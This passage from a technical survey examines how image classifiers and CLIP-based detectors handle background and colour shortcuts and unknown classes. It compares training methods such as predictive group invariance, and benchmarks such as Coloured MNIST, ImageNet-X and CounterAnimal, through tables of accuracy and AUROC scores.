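All directions perpendicular to S belong to the covariate space. Under their assumptions, changes in the covariate space do not affect the output of a fully trained linear classifier. If an unknown class differs from a known one only in those directions, no detector that uses the classifier's output can tell them apart.

An experiment with dog breeds tested this idea. One network learned 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", along with 99 other kinds of object. Another learned the same breeds as 100 separate classes. Both then had to distinguish the familiar breeds from 26 new ones. The AUROC of confidence was 51.4% for the first network and 74.0% for the second. All 15 detectors scored between 50% and 53% with the first network. A new breed is therefore a poor choice of anomaly for a network trained to label every breed "dog", because that training does not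 require it to distinguish breeds.

A similar experiment varied the task instead. When the networks learned to name an image's style rather than its object, the AUROC of confidence for new objects fell from 75.1% to 51.4%. This is consistent with Ahmed and Courville's view that the task determines which differences are semantic.

The two accounts classify colour differently in the coloured digits, although neither paper discusses this. Ahmed and Courville would call colour non-semantic, because it does not make the label correct. Colour is part of the semantic difference space as Long and colleagues define it, because most training 3s are red and most 8s are blue, so the centres of these classes differ in colour. Their definition describes what a network can learn to detect from its training set, whereas the anomaly test concerns what it should detect, and the two differ when the training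 set is biased.

The definition is also hard to apply to real networks. The object recognisers did not need to learn about style for their task, yet their confidence fell sharply on Quickdraw. Long and colleagues suggest that unintended factors can enter the space during training. If so, researchers may have to observe what a detector responds to before they know what the space contains, which makes the definition less useful for choosing anomalies in advance. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory relies on simplifying assumptions, including independent inputs.

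A network's features may also differ between known and unknown objects even when its confidence does not. Long and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's internal features to separate known classes from unknown ones. On SSB-hard, a benchmark of similar-looking new classes, it reached an AUROC of 96.8%, compared with 72.1% for confidence. The classifier was trained on examples of the unknown classes, which Ahmed and Courville assume are unavailable in practice. Still, a low anomaly score does not prove that the network's features are the same for known and unknown objects.

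### Vision-language detectors on ImageNet-X

Newer detectors often use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A user gives CLIP a list of class names, and the detector flags images that match none of them well. CLIP's training data probably included most common objects, so an "unknown" class is often just missing from the list, not from the training data.

Noda and colleagues built ImageNet-X by dividing the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 known and 500 unknown. They split groups of closely related classes, so dalmatians, for example, are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. The full-spectrum version, ImageNet-FS-X, adds altered images such as artistic renditions. They also made similar tests from wildlife photographs and satellite images. The table gives the AUROC of four of the nine detectors they compared.

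| Detector | Anomalies from other datasets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52% | 74.32% | 68.83% | 76.42% | 52.80% |
| NegLabel | 94.83% | 72.15% | 68.50% | 78.74% | 53.73% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.76% | 77.08% | 69.81% | 61.60% | 55.89% |
| NegPrompt | 92.73% | 80.95% | 75.14% | 57.62% | 56.33% |

All nine detectors scored above 90% when the anomalies came from other datasets, but the best score on ImageNet-X was 80.95%. This fits the argument that the older tests are too easy, although the unknown classes in ImageNet-X are more similar to the known ones.

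Adding altered images lowered every score by about 4 to 7 points. None of the detectors fell below 50%, unlike those that Yang and colleagues tested on sketches. Pretraining on text may have helped, but the tests also differ. In ImageNet-FS-X, known and unknown objects both appear in the altered styles, so an unusual style doesn't indicate whether an object is known. In the tests by Yang and colleagues and in the 2021 protocol, only the known objects look unfamiliar, so a detector that responds to unfamiliar settings systematically mistakes known objects for unknown ones.

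No detector was best on every test. NegPrompt led on ImageNet-X but did worst of the nine detectors on the wildlife photographs. The unknown classes in the wildlife test include photographs with no animal in them, so part of the score may reflect noticing that an animal is absent, which is simpler than recognising an unknown species.

The wildlife results also show that learning to classify known objects better can make unknown ones harder to detect. CLIP correctly classified only 7.63% of the known animals from familiar camera locations when given just their names. CoOp, which adjusts the text prompts using 16 example images per class, raised this to 40.79%. But when CoOp used the same scoring method as MCM to detect unknown animals, its AUROC was 71.35%, about 5 points lower than without the examples.

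## How training data, training method and model selection change the four scores

With standard training, the digit network scores 99.60% in distribution but only 38.72% on swapped colours. Ahmed and colleagues raised the score on swapped colours above 97% by recolouring some of the training images and, separately, by adding a penalty to the training error. How much the penalty helps depends heavily on which images the researcher uses to choose its strength.

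### Recombining colours in the training data

The minority digits in Coloured MNIST normally have ten colours of their own. In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues instead gave them the biasing colours of other digits, so that some 3s were blue and some 8s were red. They still used standard training.

| Colours of the minority group | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Semantic anomaly |
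|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated colours | 99.60% | 53.26% | 38.72% | 7.70% |
| Other digits' biasing colours | 98.67% | 85.05% | 97.56% | 46.59% |

In the usual training set every red digit is a 3, but the recombined set also contains red 8s. If the minority colours are spread evenly, one red digit in five is not a 3. Only shape distinguishes a red 3 from a red 8, so the network has to learn to recognise shapes in red, and likewise in the other eight biasing colours. It also has less reason to be confident about a red 0, because red no longer guarantees a 3.

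The recombined training set changes what the systematic test measures. All 72 mismatched pairings of digit and colour now occur in training, each in about 2.5% of a digit's images, so a blue 3 in the test is a new drawing of a combination the network has already seen. The score of 97.56% shows that the network performs well when rare combinations become common, but it doesn't show that the network can handle combinations it has never seen.

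The non-systematic test still uses unseen colours, and it is now the harder of the two, perhaps partly because the network trained on nine colours instead of nineteen and so had less training in recognising digits in varied colours.

### Predictive group invariance

Ahmed and colleagues also propose predictive group invariance (PGI), a training method that leaves the training images unchanged. It encourages the network to respond in the same way to the majority and minority images of each class. Most real datasets don't record which images belong to which group, so PGI first infers the groups.

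The main network first trains in the standard way for one epoch (one pass through the training set). Training then pauses, and a small extra network for each class splits that class's images into two groups. Each extra network uses the main network's internal features to search for the split that best exposes reliance on a shortcut, an approach Creager and colleagues proposed in 2020.

If the main network already relies on colour, it is right about the red 3s, so greater confidence would lower its error on them. It is often wrong about 3s in the shared colours, so lower confidence would reduce its error there. This conflict is greatest when the division separates the red 3s (the majority group) from the rest (the minority group).

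The inferred groups were correct for 97.26% of the images in Coloured MNIST, 98.22% in COCO-on-Colours and 80.43% in COCO-on-Places. The last figure is barely above the 80% from putting every image in the majority group, but the inferred groups were still useful in training.

Training then resumes with a penalty. Let Pc(y) be the average probability that the network gives to class y over the majority images of class c, and let Qc(y) be the same average over the minority images. The network now minimises

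ordinary training error + λ × Σc Σy Qc(y) × log(Qc(y) / Pc(y)).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. Ahmed and colleagues gradually increase λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose the network gives "3" an average probability of 0.98 on majority 3s and 0.60 on minority 3s, and divides the remainder equally among the other eight digits. The divergence for this class is

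0.60 × log(0.60/0.98) + 0.40 × log(0.05/0.0025) ≈ 0.90.

If the minority average rises to 0.90, the divergence falls to about 0.08.

A network can achieve this by relying on shape, because both groups contain the same shapes, but not easily by relying on colour, because the minority images lack the biasing colours. The penalty adjusts only the layers that compute features. The final layer, which converts features into class scores, learns only from the ordinary error.

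The network can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident about the majority images, because the penalty compares only averages. The ordinary training error makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### Rival methods

Ahmed and colleagues compared PGI with five other approaches, all using the same inferred groups. Ye and colleagues' comparison also included versions of REx (there called VREx), Group DRO and MMD matching. REx evens out the groups' average errors, Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the larger error, and MMD matching aligns the groups' features, here separately for each class. IRM penalises the network if making all its answers more confident, or all less confident, would reduce the error within a group. Reweighting multiplies the error on each majority image by 1/(λ + 1), so that the majority counts for less.

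On the digits, class-by-class versions of IRM, REx and Group DRO did better on swapped colours than the ordinary versions. REx, for instance, rose from 71.18% to 80.01%.

### Reading a four-score profile

The four scores of a trained network form a profile. The following table gives the average profiles on Coloured MNIST over five runs.

| Method | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Semantic anomaly |
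|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.60% | 53.26% | 38.72% | 7.70% |
| IRM | 99.47% | 63.24% | 55.19% | 11.54% |
| REx | 98.95% | 72.12% | 71.18% | 15.54% |
| Group DRO | 89.47% | 70.53% | 79.17% | 35.15% |
| Reweighting | 98.51% | 75.01% | 84.85% | 28.60% |
| MMD matching | 99.40% | 97.17% | 97.86% | 78.32% |
| PGI | 99.05% | 98.58% | 98.48% | 89.42% |

PGI recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. Its three accuracies are all above 98% and within 0.6 points of each other. It also does better on the other three tests than standard training on the recombined colours, even though its training set contains no red 8s.

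PGI and MMD matching differ by less than 1.5 points in accuracy on every test, but by 11 points in anomaly score. Group DRO and reweighting score higher on swapped colours (the systematic shift) than on new colours (the non-systematic shift), so the systematic test is not always harder.

The differences between methods are more complicated on COCO-on-Colours, where the objects are harder to recognise.

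| Method | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Semantic anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.57% | 26.81% | 1.10% | 5.47% |
| REx | 91.69% | 36.57% | 2.69% | 5.73% |
| Group DRO | 43.06% | 41.32% | 43.24% | 20.05% |
| Reweighting | 42.42% | 47.56% | 49.12% | 18.15% |
| MMD matching | 89.87% | 55.02% | 27.36% | 8.82% |
| PGI | 78.23% | 55.57% | 51.62% | 18.84% |

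Group DRO has almost the same accuracy on all three accuracy tests, but it misclassifies more than half of the images even when the objects have their usual backgrounds. The gap between in-distribution and systematic accuracy closed partly because in-distribution accuracy fell by 47.5 points, so the small gap alone is not evidence that Group DRO solved the problem. In-distribution accuracy may have fallen because the network learned mainly from the minority group, which has only 160 images per class.

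REx is right about 92% of the time on usual backgrounds and 3% of the time on swapped ones, while Group DRO is right about 43% of the time on both. Averaging the three accuracies would hide this difference, because the mean is 43.7% for REx and 42.5% for Group DRO. Including the anomaly score would make the average even harder to interpret, because average precision is not a percentage of correct answers.

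A weighted average makes sense if a user knows how often each situation will occur. Suppose a share s of the images in use have another class's background and the rest follow the training proportions. The expected accuracy is then

(1 − s) × in-distribution accuracy + s × systematic-shift accuracy.

This calculation is not in the paper. Among the methods in the table, REx is best if s is below about 7%, MMD matching between 7% and 32%, and PGI above that. Group DRO and reweighting are never best, because PGI beats them on both tests. Ahmed and colleagues say more generally that users may want to choose a trade-off based on how often they expect unusual images.

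On COCO-on-Places, most methods hardly improve on standard training. IRM, REx and reweighting score within about 1.2 points of it under systematic shift. The next table shows the two best methods, including versions given the true groups instead of inferred ones.

| Method | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Semantic anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.06% | 45.25% | 29.18% | 9.21% |
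| MMD matching | 79.64% | 49.44% | 35.86% | 9.80% |
| PGI | 75.00% | 46.10% | 36.25% | 11.12% |
| MMD matching, true groups | 75.05% | 47.88% | 37.40% | 10.76% |
| PGI, true groups | 70.63% | 48.11% | 42.69% | 12.56% |

Errors in the inferred groups explain only part of the weak performance. With the true groups, PGI still scores 28 points lower on swapped scenes than in distribution, and its anomaly score is only slightly above chance (about 10%). The gap between in-distribution and systematic accuracy is 23.9 points smaller than with standard training, but 10.4 of those points come from lower in-distribution accuracy.

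### How the validation images change the scores

For the strength of the penalty alone, Ahmed and colleagues tried 17 values between 0.0001 and 100,000. They kept the one that did best on the validation set, so the images in that set influenced all four scores. For the results above, half of the validation images had unseen backgrounds and half had the biasing background of another class. The authors then repeated the selection with other validation images. These are the results for PGI on Coloured MNIST:

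| Validation images | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Semantic anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and swapped colours | 99.05% | 98.58% | 98.48% | 89.42% |
| Unseen colours only | 99.31% | 98.21% | 97.54% | 76.00% |
| Unseen colours and in-distribution images | 99.30% | 98.31% | 97.48% | 76.07% |
| In-distribution images only | 99.69% | 63.62% | 58.18% | 11.81% |

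Choosing settings by in-distribution accuracy lowers PGI's accuracy on swapped colours by 40 points, because the good and bad settings differ by less than one point in distribution and the slightly more accurate ones rely more on colour. This selection method also removes most of the differences between training methods. MMD matching falls from 97.86% to 51.06% on swapped colours, and reweighting, at 58.09%, almost equals PGI.

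The effect on Group DRO is more striking. When Ahmed and colleagues selected its settings for COCO-on-Colours by in-distribution accuracy, it scored 91.44% in distribution and 0.56% on swapped backgrounds, instead of about 43% on both. The flat profile in the earlier table therefore depends on both Group DRO and how its settings were selected.

A training method can improve scores under shift without lowering the in-distribution score. With models selected by in-distribution accuracy, MMD matching beat standard training on all four COCO-on-Colours tests, scoring 92.51% in distribution, 44.59% under non-systematic shift, 10.48% under systematic shift and 6.05% on semantic anomalies. It still misclassified almost nine in ten images under systematic shift, where the backgrounds are swapped.

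### Does tuning on a shift defeat the test?

A test of unexpected combinations is less informative if the researcher has already used such combinations to choose the settings. The network never trains on the validation images, but the researcher uses them to learn which penalty strength works on swapped backgrounds. Someone preparing for a truly unexpected shift would not have that information.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that users of these methods will not usually have data that match the unexpected situation. They present their main comparison as showing what the methods can achieve, and the other model selections as evidence that some improvement remains without swapped validation images.

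That reply is convincing for the digits, where PGI still scores 97.54% on swapped colours after selection on unseen colours alone. It is less convincing for COCO-on-Colours, where PGI's systematic score falls from 51.62% to 38.85% after selection on unseen colours alone. After selection on in-distribution images alone, it falls to 2.81%, close to the 1.10% of standard training. For each validation set, the paper's main text shows only the method with the best results under shift, which makes selection by in-distribution accuracy look more successful than it was for most methods.

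Selecting models on unseen backgrounds also assumes that backgrounds will change while the objects stay the same. This is a weaker assumption than that we know which combinations will occur, but this selection method would not help if the objects changed unexpectedly.

Inferring the groups also used some privileged information. Ahmed and colleagues used the true group labels of 20 validation images per class to design the extra networks on Coloured MNIST, and similar small sets to adjust one setting on each dataset. They suggest using classification accuracy for this instead, but did not try it.

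The objection applies less to the anomaly test, because none of the validation sets contained zeros or motorcycles. PGI's score of 89.42% on the digits is therefore a by-product of selecting for accuracy under shift. The score falls to 76.00% with only unseen colours, so it still depends on that selection.

### Changing the network instead of the penalty

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) changes the network's design so that it does not need group labels. An OccamNet has several exits, each of which can classify the image without using the later layers. During training, later exits give more weight to images that earlier exits classify poorly. In use, the network stops at the first exit whose answer it estimates is likely to be right.

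An OccamNet also learns to base its answer on a small part of the image. It estimates how strongly each location indicates each class. Training pushes these estimates towards equal probabilities for all classes wherever the evidence for the correct class is below average. This reduces the background's influence on the final answer, provided the strongest evidence comes from the object.

Shrestha and colleagues call this a preference for simpler hypotheses. In their view, a network that needs only a digit's shape uses a simpler hypothesis than one that combines its shape, colour and background. This is different from a preference for simple features, which often causes shortcuts.

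They tested the design on COCO-on-Places, with a ResNet-18 as the ordinary network. *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2023) later added results for a Bayesian network, which keeps several versions of its weights and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. The paper's "sharpening" method retrains the final layers to reduce this disagreement, with more emphasis on uncertain images. The table combines the two sets of results.

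| Network and method | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Semantic anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 84.9% | 53.2% | 35.6% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-18, PGI with true groups | 77.5% | 52.8% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| OccamNet | 84.0% | 55.8% | 43.4% | 22.3% |
| OccamNet, PGI with true groups | 82.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 21.6% |
| Bayesian ResNet-18 | 84.3% | 49.7% | 33.0% | not reported |
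| Bayesian ResNet-18, sharpened | 85.6% | 51.2% | 34.9% | not reported |

The OccamNet matches PGI on swapped scenes but loses only 0.9 points in distribution, compared with 7.4 for PGI. Both parts of the design contribute to the systematic score, which falls from 43.4% to 37.1% without the restriction on image locations and to 35.0% with a single exit, about the same as standard training. The anomaly scores differ by less than the variation between runs, so they do not show a clear improvement.

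These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2021. The ordinary network is different and starts from higher accuracies. Shrestha and colleagues also describe the normal images in their anomaly test as in-distribution, whereas the 2021 protocol puts known objects on new backgrounds. Using in-distribution images would make anomalies easier to separate, which could explain why standard training scores 20.1% instead of 9.21%. They also selected their settings on images with unbiased backgrounds, so the objection about tuning applies to the OccamNet too.

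In the Bayesian experiments, how well sharpening performs depends on the baseline. Sharpening raises all three accuracies above the unsharpened Bayesian network's. But the sharpened network still scores below an ordinary ResNet-18 with standard training on both shifted tests, because the Bayesian network started from lower scores. Stone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### When the groups hide part of the problem

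PGI can discourage a network from using a misleading feature only if the two groups show that the feature is unreliable. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) derive two conditions for methods that require a network to behave consistently across groups. Label balance requires the classes to occur in the same proportions in every group. Falsity exposure requires the relationship between the label and any misleading feature that predicts it to differ between groups.

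Both conditions hold for the majority and minority groups in Coloured MNIST, according to Chen and colleagues. Falsity exposure can fail when a dataset has two misleading features. Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of images, a small patch matches it in 80%, and the two are independent within each class. If the groups split the images by whether colour matches the label, the patch still matches the label in 80% of each group. A network can therefore use the patch in the same way in both groups, and a penalty on differences between the groups does not prevent this.

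To test this, Chen and colleagues built a two-class version of MNIST with an added colour and patch. As in the earlier Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most about 75% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test images for settings chosen by in-distribution accuracy and for settings chosen by accuracy on images from the test distribution.

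| Method | Selected in distribution | Selected on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.64% | 54.53% |
| PGI, majority and minority groups | 51.07% | 64.27% |
| PGI, new groups | 62.52% | 67.26% |

The new groups come from SCILL, the method Chen and colleagues propose. It divides the images until an early model's answers no longer predict the label within each group, then reweights the images to balance the classes. A further experiment, with IRM instead of PGI, suggests that the original division is itself a problem, not just errors in inferring it. With the true majority and minority groups, IRM scored only 50.67% when Chen and colleagues selected its settings using in-distribution data.

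Labels can be unbalanced in real data too. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other.

Neither condition obviously explains the limited gains on COCO-on-Places. Its classes are equally large and its minority scenes are not tied to any class, so the true groups appear to meet both conditions, as they do for the coloured digits. Chen and colleagues present the conditions as necessary, so meeting them may not be enough. Other obstacles could include the small number of minority images or the difficulty of recognising objects in 64-by-64 images.

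*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis et al., 2023) uses MPI3D images to build a different task, in which some combinations of attributes never appear in training. In this respect the task is closer to the original coloured digits, which include no red 8s, than to the recombined version.

### Recent methods and partial profiles

More recent work addresses some of the same difficulties, but its results do not always cover all four tests. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) let the strength of an IRM-style penalty change during training instead of fixing it in advance. A second network learns to increase the penalty while the main network learns to reduce its total error. This could make the result less dependent on one of the settings that Ahmed and colleagues had to choose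 with validation images.

On a ten-class Colored MNIST with red, green and blue backgrounds, the best version reached 96.71% accuracy, compared with 95.02% for the corresponding method with a fixed penalty strength. This is a single score on a different dataset, so it does not separately show how the method would perform on new colours, swapped colours and unknown digits.

Other recent results concern only the detection of unknown classes. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test similar to the semantic anomaly test. In the paper's version, every normal image comes from an altered version of ImageNet, while the unknown classes appear in ordinary ImageNet photographs. The paper's detector, CoOD, reached an AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 69.0% for the best rival detector. The paper attributes the result to a score that depends more on how an object's parts fit together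 than on its appearance.

Training can also make this kind of detection harder. Noda and colleagues found that CLIP-based detectors that also learn from a few example images are more sensitive to changes in the appearance of known objects than those that use only class names. For all the methods they compared, AUROC was more than 20% lower on a corrupted version of ImageNet than on the original.

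## From pasted images to photographs and large pretrained models

Ahmed and colleagues trained their networks only on pasted images, so they knew every background in the training set and how often it appeared with each class. Researchers now often test networks that other people have trained on ordinary photographs, or on images and captions from the web. The four tests are harder to interpret for these networks because pasted objects are unusual inputs for a network trained only on photographs, real backgrounds provide useful information about the class, and nobody has a full list of the backgrounds in a web-scale training set.

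### Artefacts of pasting

A pasted object may have rough edges, be the wrong size for its surroundings or be lit from an impossible direction. A network could therefore misclassify a boat pasted into a canyon because of these flaws rather than because of the canyon. The same-class control from the Backgrounds Challenge removes most of the effect of such flaws.

The control works less well when a flaw depends on the background. A white bird cut out of a snowy photograph may have a pale fringe, which is invisible on snow but obvious on grass. Object size can have a similar effect, because a small object gives the network less evidence to outweigh a misleading scene. *Corner Cases* (2025) studies object size and position as separate difficulties. It also includes a version with strongly misleading backgrounds, which puts nine dog breeds and box turtles in front of scenes from classes such as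 volleyball and geyser.

Bersch and colleagues tested whether pasting could explain why accuracy falls as object and background become more dissimilar. They checked all 1,137 of their emptied ImageNet scenes by eye, then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of them, which gave 953,862 images. They randomised each object's size and position and made small random changes to its brightness and rotation, regardless of how well it matched the scene.

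Averaged over 35 models, accuracy was 14.46 points lower for the 25 most dissimilar classes than for the 25 most similar. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the images, such as the object's area and its distance from the border, and none correlated with dissimilarity more strongly than 0.027. When they fitted a regression that controlled for position, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out, the drop shrank to 9.93 points but remained in all 35 models. On a separate sample of 30,000 images, adding measurements of the contrast at the object's edge hardly changed the result.

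Most of the reduction from 14.46 to 9.93 points came from the cut-outs, some of which were harder to recognise on any background. Rough edges or size alone are unlikely to explain the rest of the fall. But Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a visual mismatch between a particular object and scene.

Cutting objects out more accurately does not fix every problem. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of erasing a skier from a photograph and filling the hole, which leaves the skis floating in the air. The paper's method, DecoupleGen, generates the whole picture again. It adapts a text-to-image model to each photograph, so that the model learns new "words" for its contents, and then prompts the model for the same object in a different setting.

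Liang and colleagues used the generated pictures for training, not testing. Their version of NICO, a collection of photographs, shows 60 kinds of object in six contexts, and some pairings of object and context are much rarer than others. Each generated set contained 229,000 images and evened out the pairings. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy over all test images and on the pairing with the lowest accuracy.

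| Training images | All test images | Worst pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.3% | 35.0% |
| With ordinary text-to-image pictures | 85.2% | 33.5% |
| With Feedback Guidance pictures | 85.3% | 49.2% |
| With DecoupleGen pictures | 85.8% | 49.2% |

The ordinary generated pictures evened out the pairings but did not help. Feedback Guidance, which uses a classifier's uncertainty to steer the generator, did as well on the worst pairing as staying close to the original photographs.

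Generated pictures could also serve as test images without cut edges, but the generator may have learned the same associations as the network under test, so a request for skis alone may also produce a skier. In their experiments on COCO, Liang and colleagues therefore used a segmentation program to find and discard pictures that still contained the object that usually appears with the requested one.

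### When the background is informative

A network that ignores backgrounds may lose accuracy in ordinary use. Bersch and colleagues placed cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, and accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Part of this loss may come from the cutting or from how unusual a blank background is, so it is not an exact measure of how much the original background helps.

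Their images without objects give more direct evidence. Six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, while random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. When the models were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with about 3% by chance. The scenery therefore helps narrow down the likely objects even when the models do not identify the right one.

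This is a reason not to treat the systematic shift score as the only goal, but it does not invalidate the test. A network can use a beach as evidence for a boat and still recognise a boat in a canyon, provided it gives the object more weight when the two conflict. Peng, Xie and colleagues try to achieve this in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), using CLIP zero-shot, meaning without further training on the task.

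CLIP represents each image as a list of numbers, f. Peng and colleagues split it into four parts:

f = e(x) + e(z) + r(x, z) + η

Here e(x) is the contribution of the object x, e(z) is that of the background z, r(x, z) is what their combination adds, and η is the remainder. The match between an image and a class name is the sum of the matches for these four parts. A photograph of an empty sea can therefore score well for "albatross" through e(z) alone.

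To estimate the background's contribution, the method gives more weight to patches of the image that match none of the class names well. It then subtracts a multiple λ of the background's score for each class c:

corrected score(c) = score(image, c) − λ × score

The subtraction is meant to preserve r(x, z), so that a familiar combination can still help. The method then blends the object's representation with those of other scenes and averages the resulting scores. The other scenes can come from photographs, other test images or written descriptions.

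One of their tests used UrbanCars, which has two classes, urban and country cars, each with a usual background and a usual accompanying object. The table gives the accuracy of one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, with and without two corrections. TBD is an earlier method that alters the network's internal representation.

| Method | Usual surroundings | Background swapped | Accompanying object swapped |
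|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.0% | 37.2% | 70.0% |
| TBD | 58.0% | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| Calibration with written scenes | 89.6% | 48.0% | 78.0% |

On swapped backgrounds, CLIP scores below the 50% expected from guessing, as the COCO-on-Colours network did. TBD has similar scores in all three columns, but they are all close to chance. Calibration raises all three scores, so relying less on the background need not lower accuracy in usual surroundings. However, accuracy on swapped backgrounds is still slightly below chance.

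### What "unseen" means after training on the web

Searching two billion captioned images for a particular background is impractical, and outsiders cannot do it if the collection is private. A collection that large probably includes almost every common type of scene. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues also point to evidence that CLIP's training data contain earlier benchmarks for distribution shift.

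CLIP's training data may include many pictures of polar bears and many of grass, but few of polar bears on grass. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test such cases with unedited photographs. They collected recent pictures of animals from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and kept the classes whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each class, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group.

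The resulting dataset covers 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The version of CLIP used to select the groups recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

The table gives results for five of the 21 versions of CLIP in the main comparison. B, L and bigG are network sizes, in increasing order. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the error rate in the hard group divided by that in the easy group.

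| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 points | 1.9 |

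Wang and colleagues used the first network to select the groups, so part of its 30-point drop comes from the selection. The drops in the other networks are better evidence that different versions of CLIP share the weakness. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more carefully filtered training data reduce reliance on the background, while more data alone does not.

The larger networks' smaller drop may reflect better recognition of animals in general, not less dependence on the scene. Larger networks make fewer errors in both groups, but they still make nearly twice as many in the hard group as in the other. Across all 21 networks, this ratio lies between 1.5 and 2.1, and it is no lower for the larger ones. Users still benefit because they encounter fewer errors on unusual backgrounds.

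Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP. Wang and colleagues chose the groups to expose CLIP's weaknesses, so this does not prove that ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds in general. *From What to How* (2025) tested a different collection of misleading cues and found CLIP more robust to them than linear classifiers, although CLIP had more trouble with text inside the image and ambiguous names such as "crane".

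### Whether natural photographs isolate the background

Natural photographs have no pasting artefacts, but the object often changes along with the background. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in front of water is usually standing. CounterAnimal therefore does not keep the semantic factor fixed, unlike the digit tests, which recolour the same shapes.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues measured how much the background matters. They cut out the animals with a segmentation program, placed them on plain grey and enlarged them to fill the image. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the gap remained without any scenery, so the animals in the hard group were probably harder to recognise in themselves. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background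 contributes to the gap but may not be its main cause.

The 8.5-point figure comes from a version that uses the correct label to pick out the animal segment. A version without labels gave 8.8 points, so using the label hardly affects the conclusion. With AlphaCLIP, which keeps the background but receives a map of where the object is, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

Removing the background helped much more on images from ImageNet-D with difficult backgrounds, where the label-free version raised CLIP's accuracy from 17.6% to 60.4%. But on the Mixed-Rand images of ImageNet-9, the same version lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%. When the correct label guided the choice of segment, accuracy rose to 95.2%, so the main difficulty there was finding the right object.

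Scores for the same type of network can also differ greatly between papers. On waterbirds, Rubinstein and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for an unmodified CLIP ViT-L/14, while Peng and colleagues report 52.51%. The gap may come from differences in training data, the wording of the class names or other parts of the procedure. A reader comparing papers could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement in robustness.

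### Out-of-context photographs

Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, searched COCO for photographs that already show objects in unusual settings. The network must decide whether a given object, such as a bowl, is present. Hard positives contain the object without its usual context. Hard negatives show the usual context without the object, such as a dining table set with plates but no bowls.

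To find the usual context automatically, Madras and Zemel use the outlines that people have drawn around everything in the photographs. For an object Y and a possible context C, they calculate

A(C, Y) = E[area(C) − area(Y), given that Y is present].

C counts as context if this average exceeds 0.05, which means it usually accompanies the object and takes up more of the picture. The rule pairs cars with roads, cows with grass and bowls with dining tables. A second rule compares a photograph's captions with the average caption for that object, so it reflects the overall scene instead of individual items.

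The first rule treats a photograph of the inside of an airplane as a hard positive because no sky is visible. This is a poor test of background reliance, since an airplane looks completely different from the inside. The second rule selects a photograph of an airplane in an unusual scene, even though the sky is visible.

The table matches these collections with the closest of the four tests.

| Test images | Closest test | Main difference |
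|---|---|---|
| Hard positives in COCO | non-systematic or systematic shift | the new setting may or may not suggest another object |
| Hard negatives in COCO | semantic anomaly | "not present" is a correct answer |
| Worst pairing in NICO | systematic shift | the pairing may occur in training |
| UrbanCars, background swapped | systematic shift | the pairings in CLIP's training data are unknown |
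| CounterAnimal, hard group | systematic shift | the setting need not be typical of another class |

None of them closely matches the non-systematic test. A photographer can find a polar bear on grass, but it is much harder to find a setting that appears nowhere in a web-scale training set, and harder still to verify that it is absent.

### Multimodal language models

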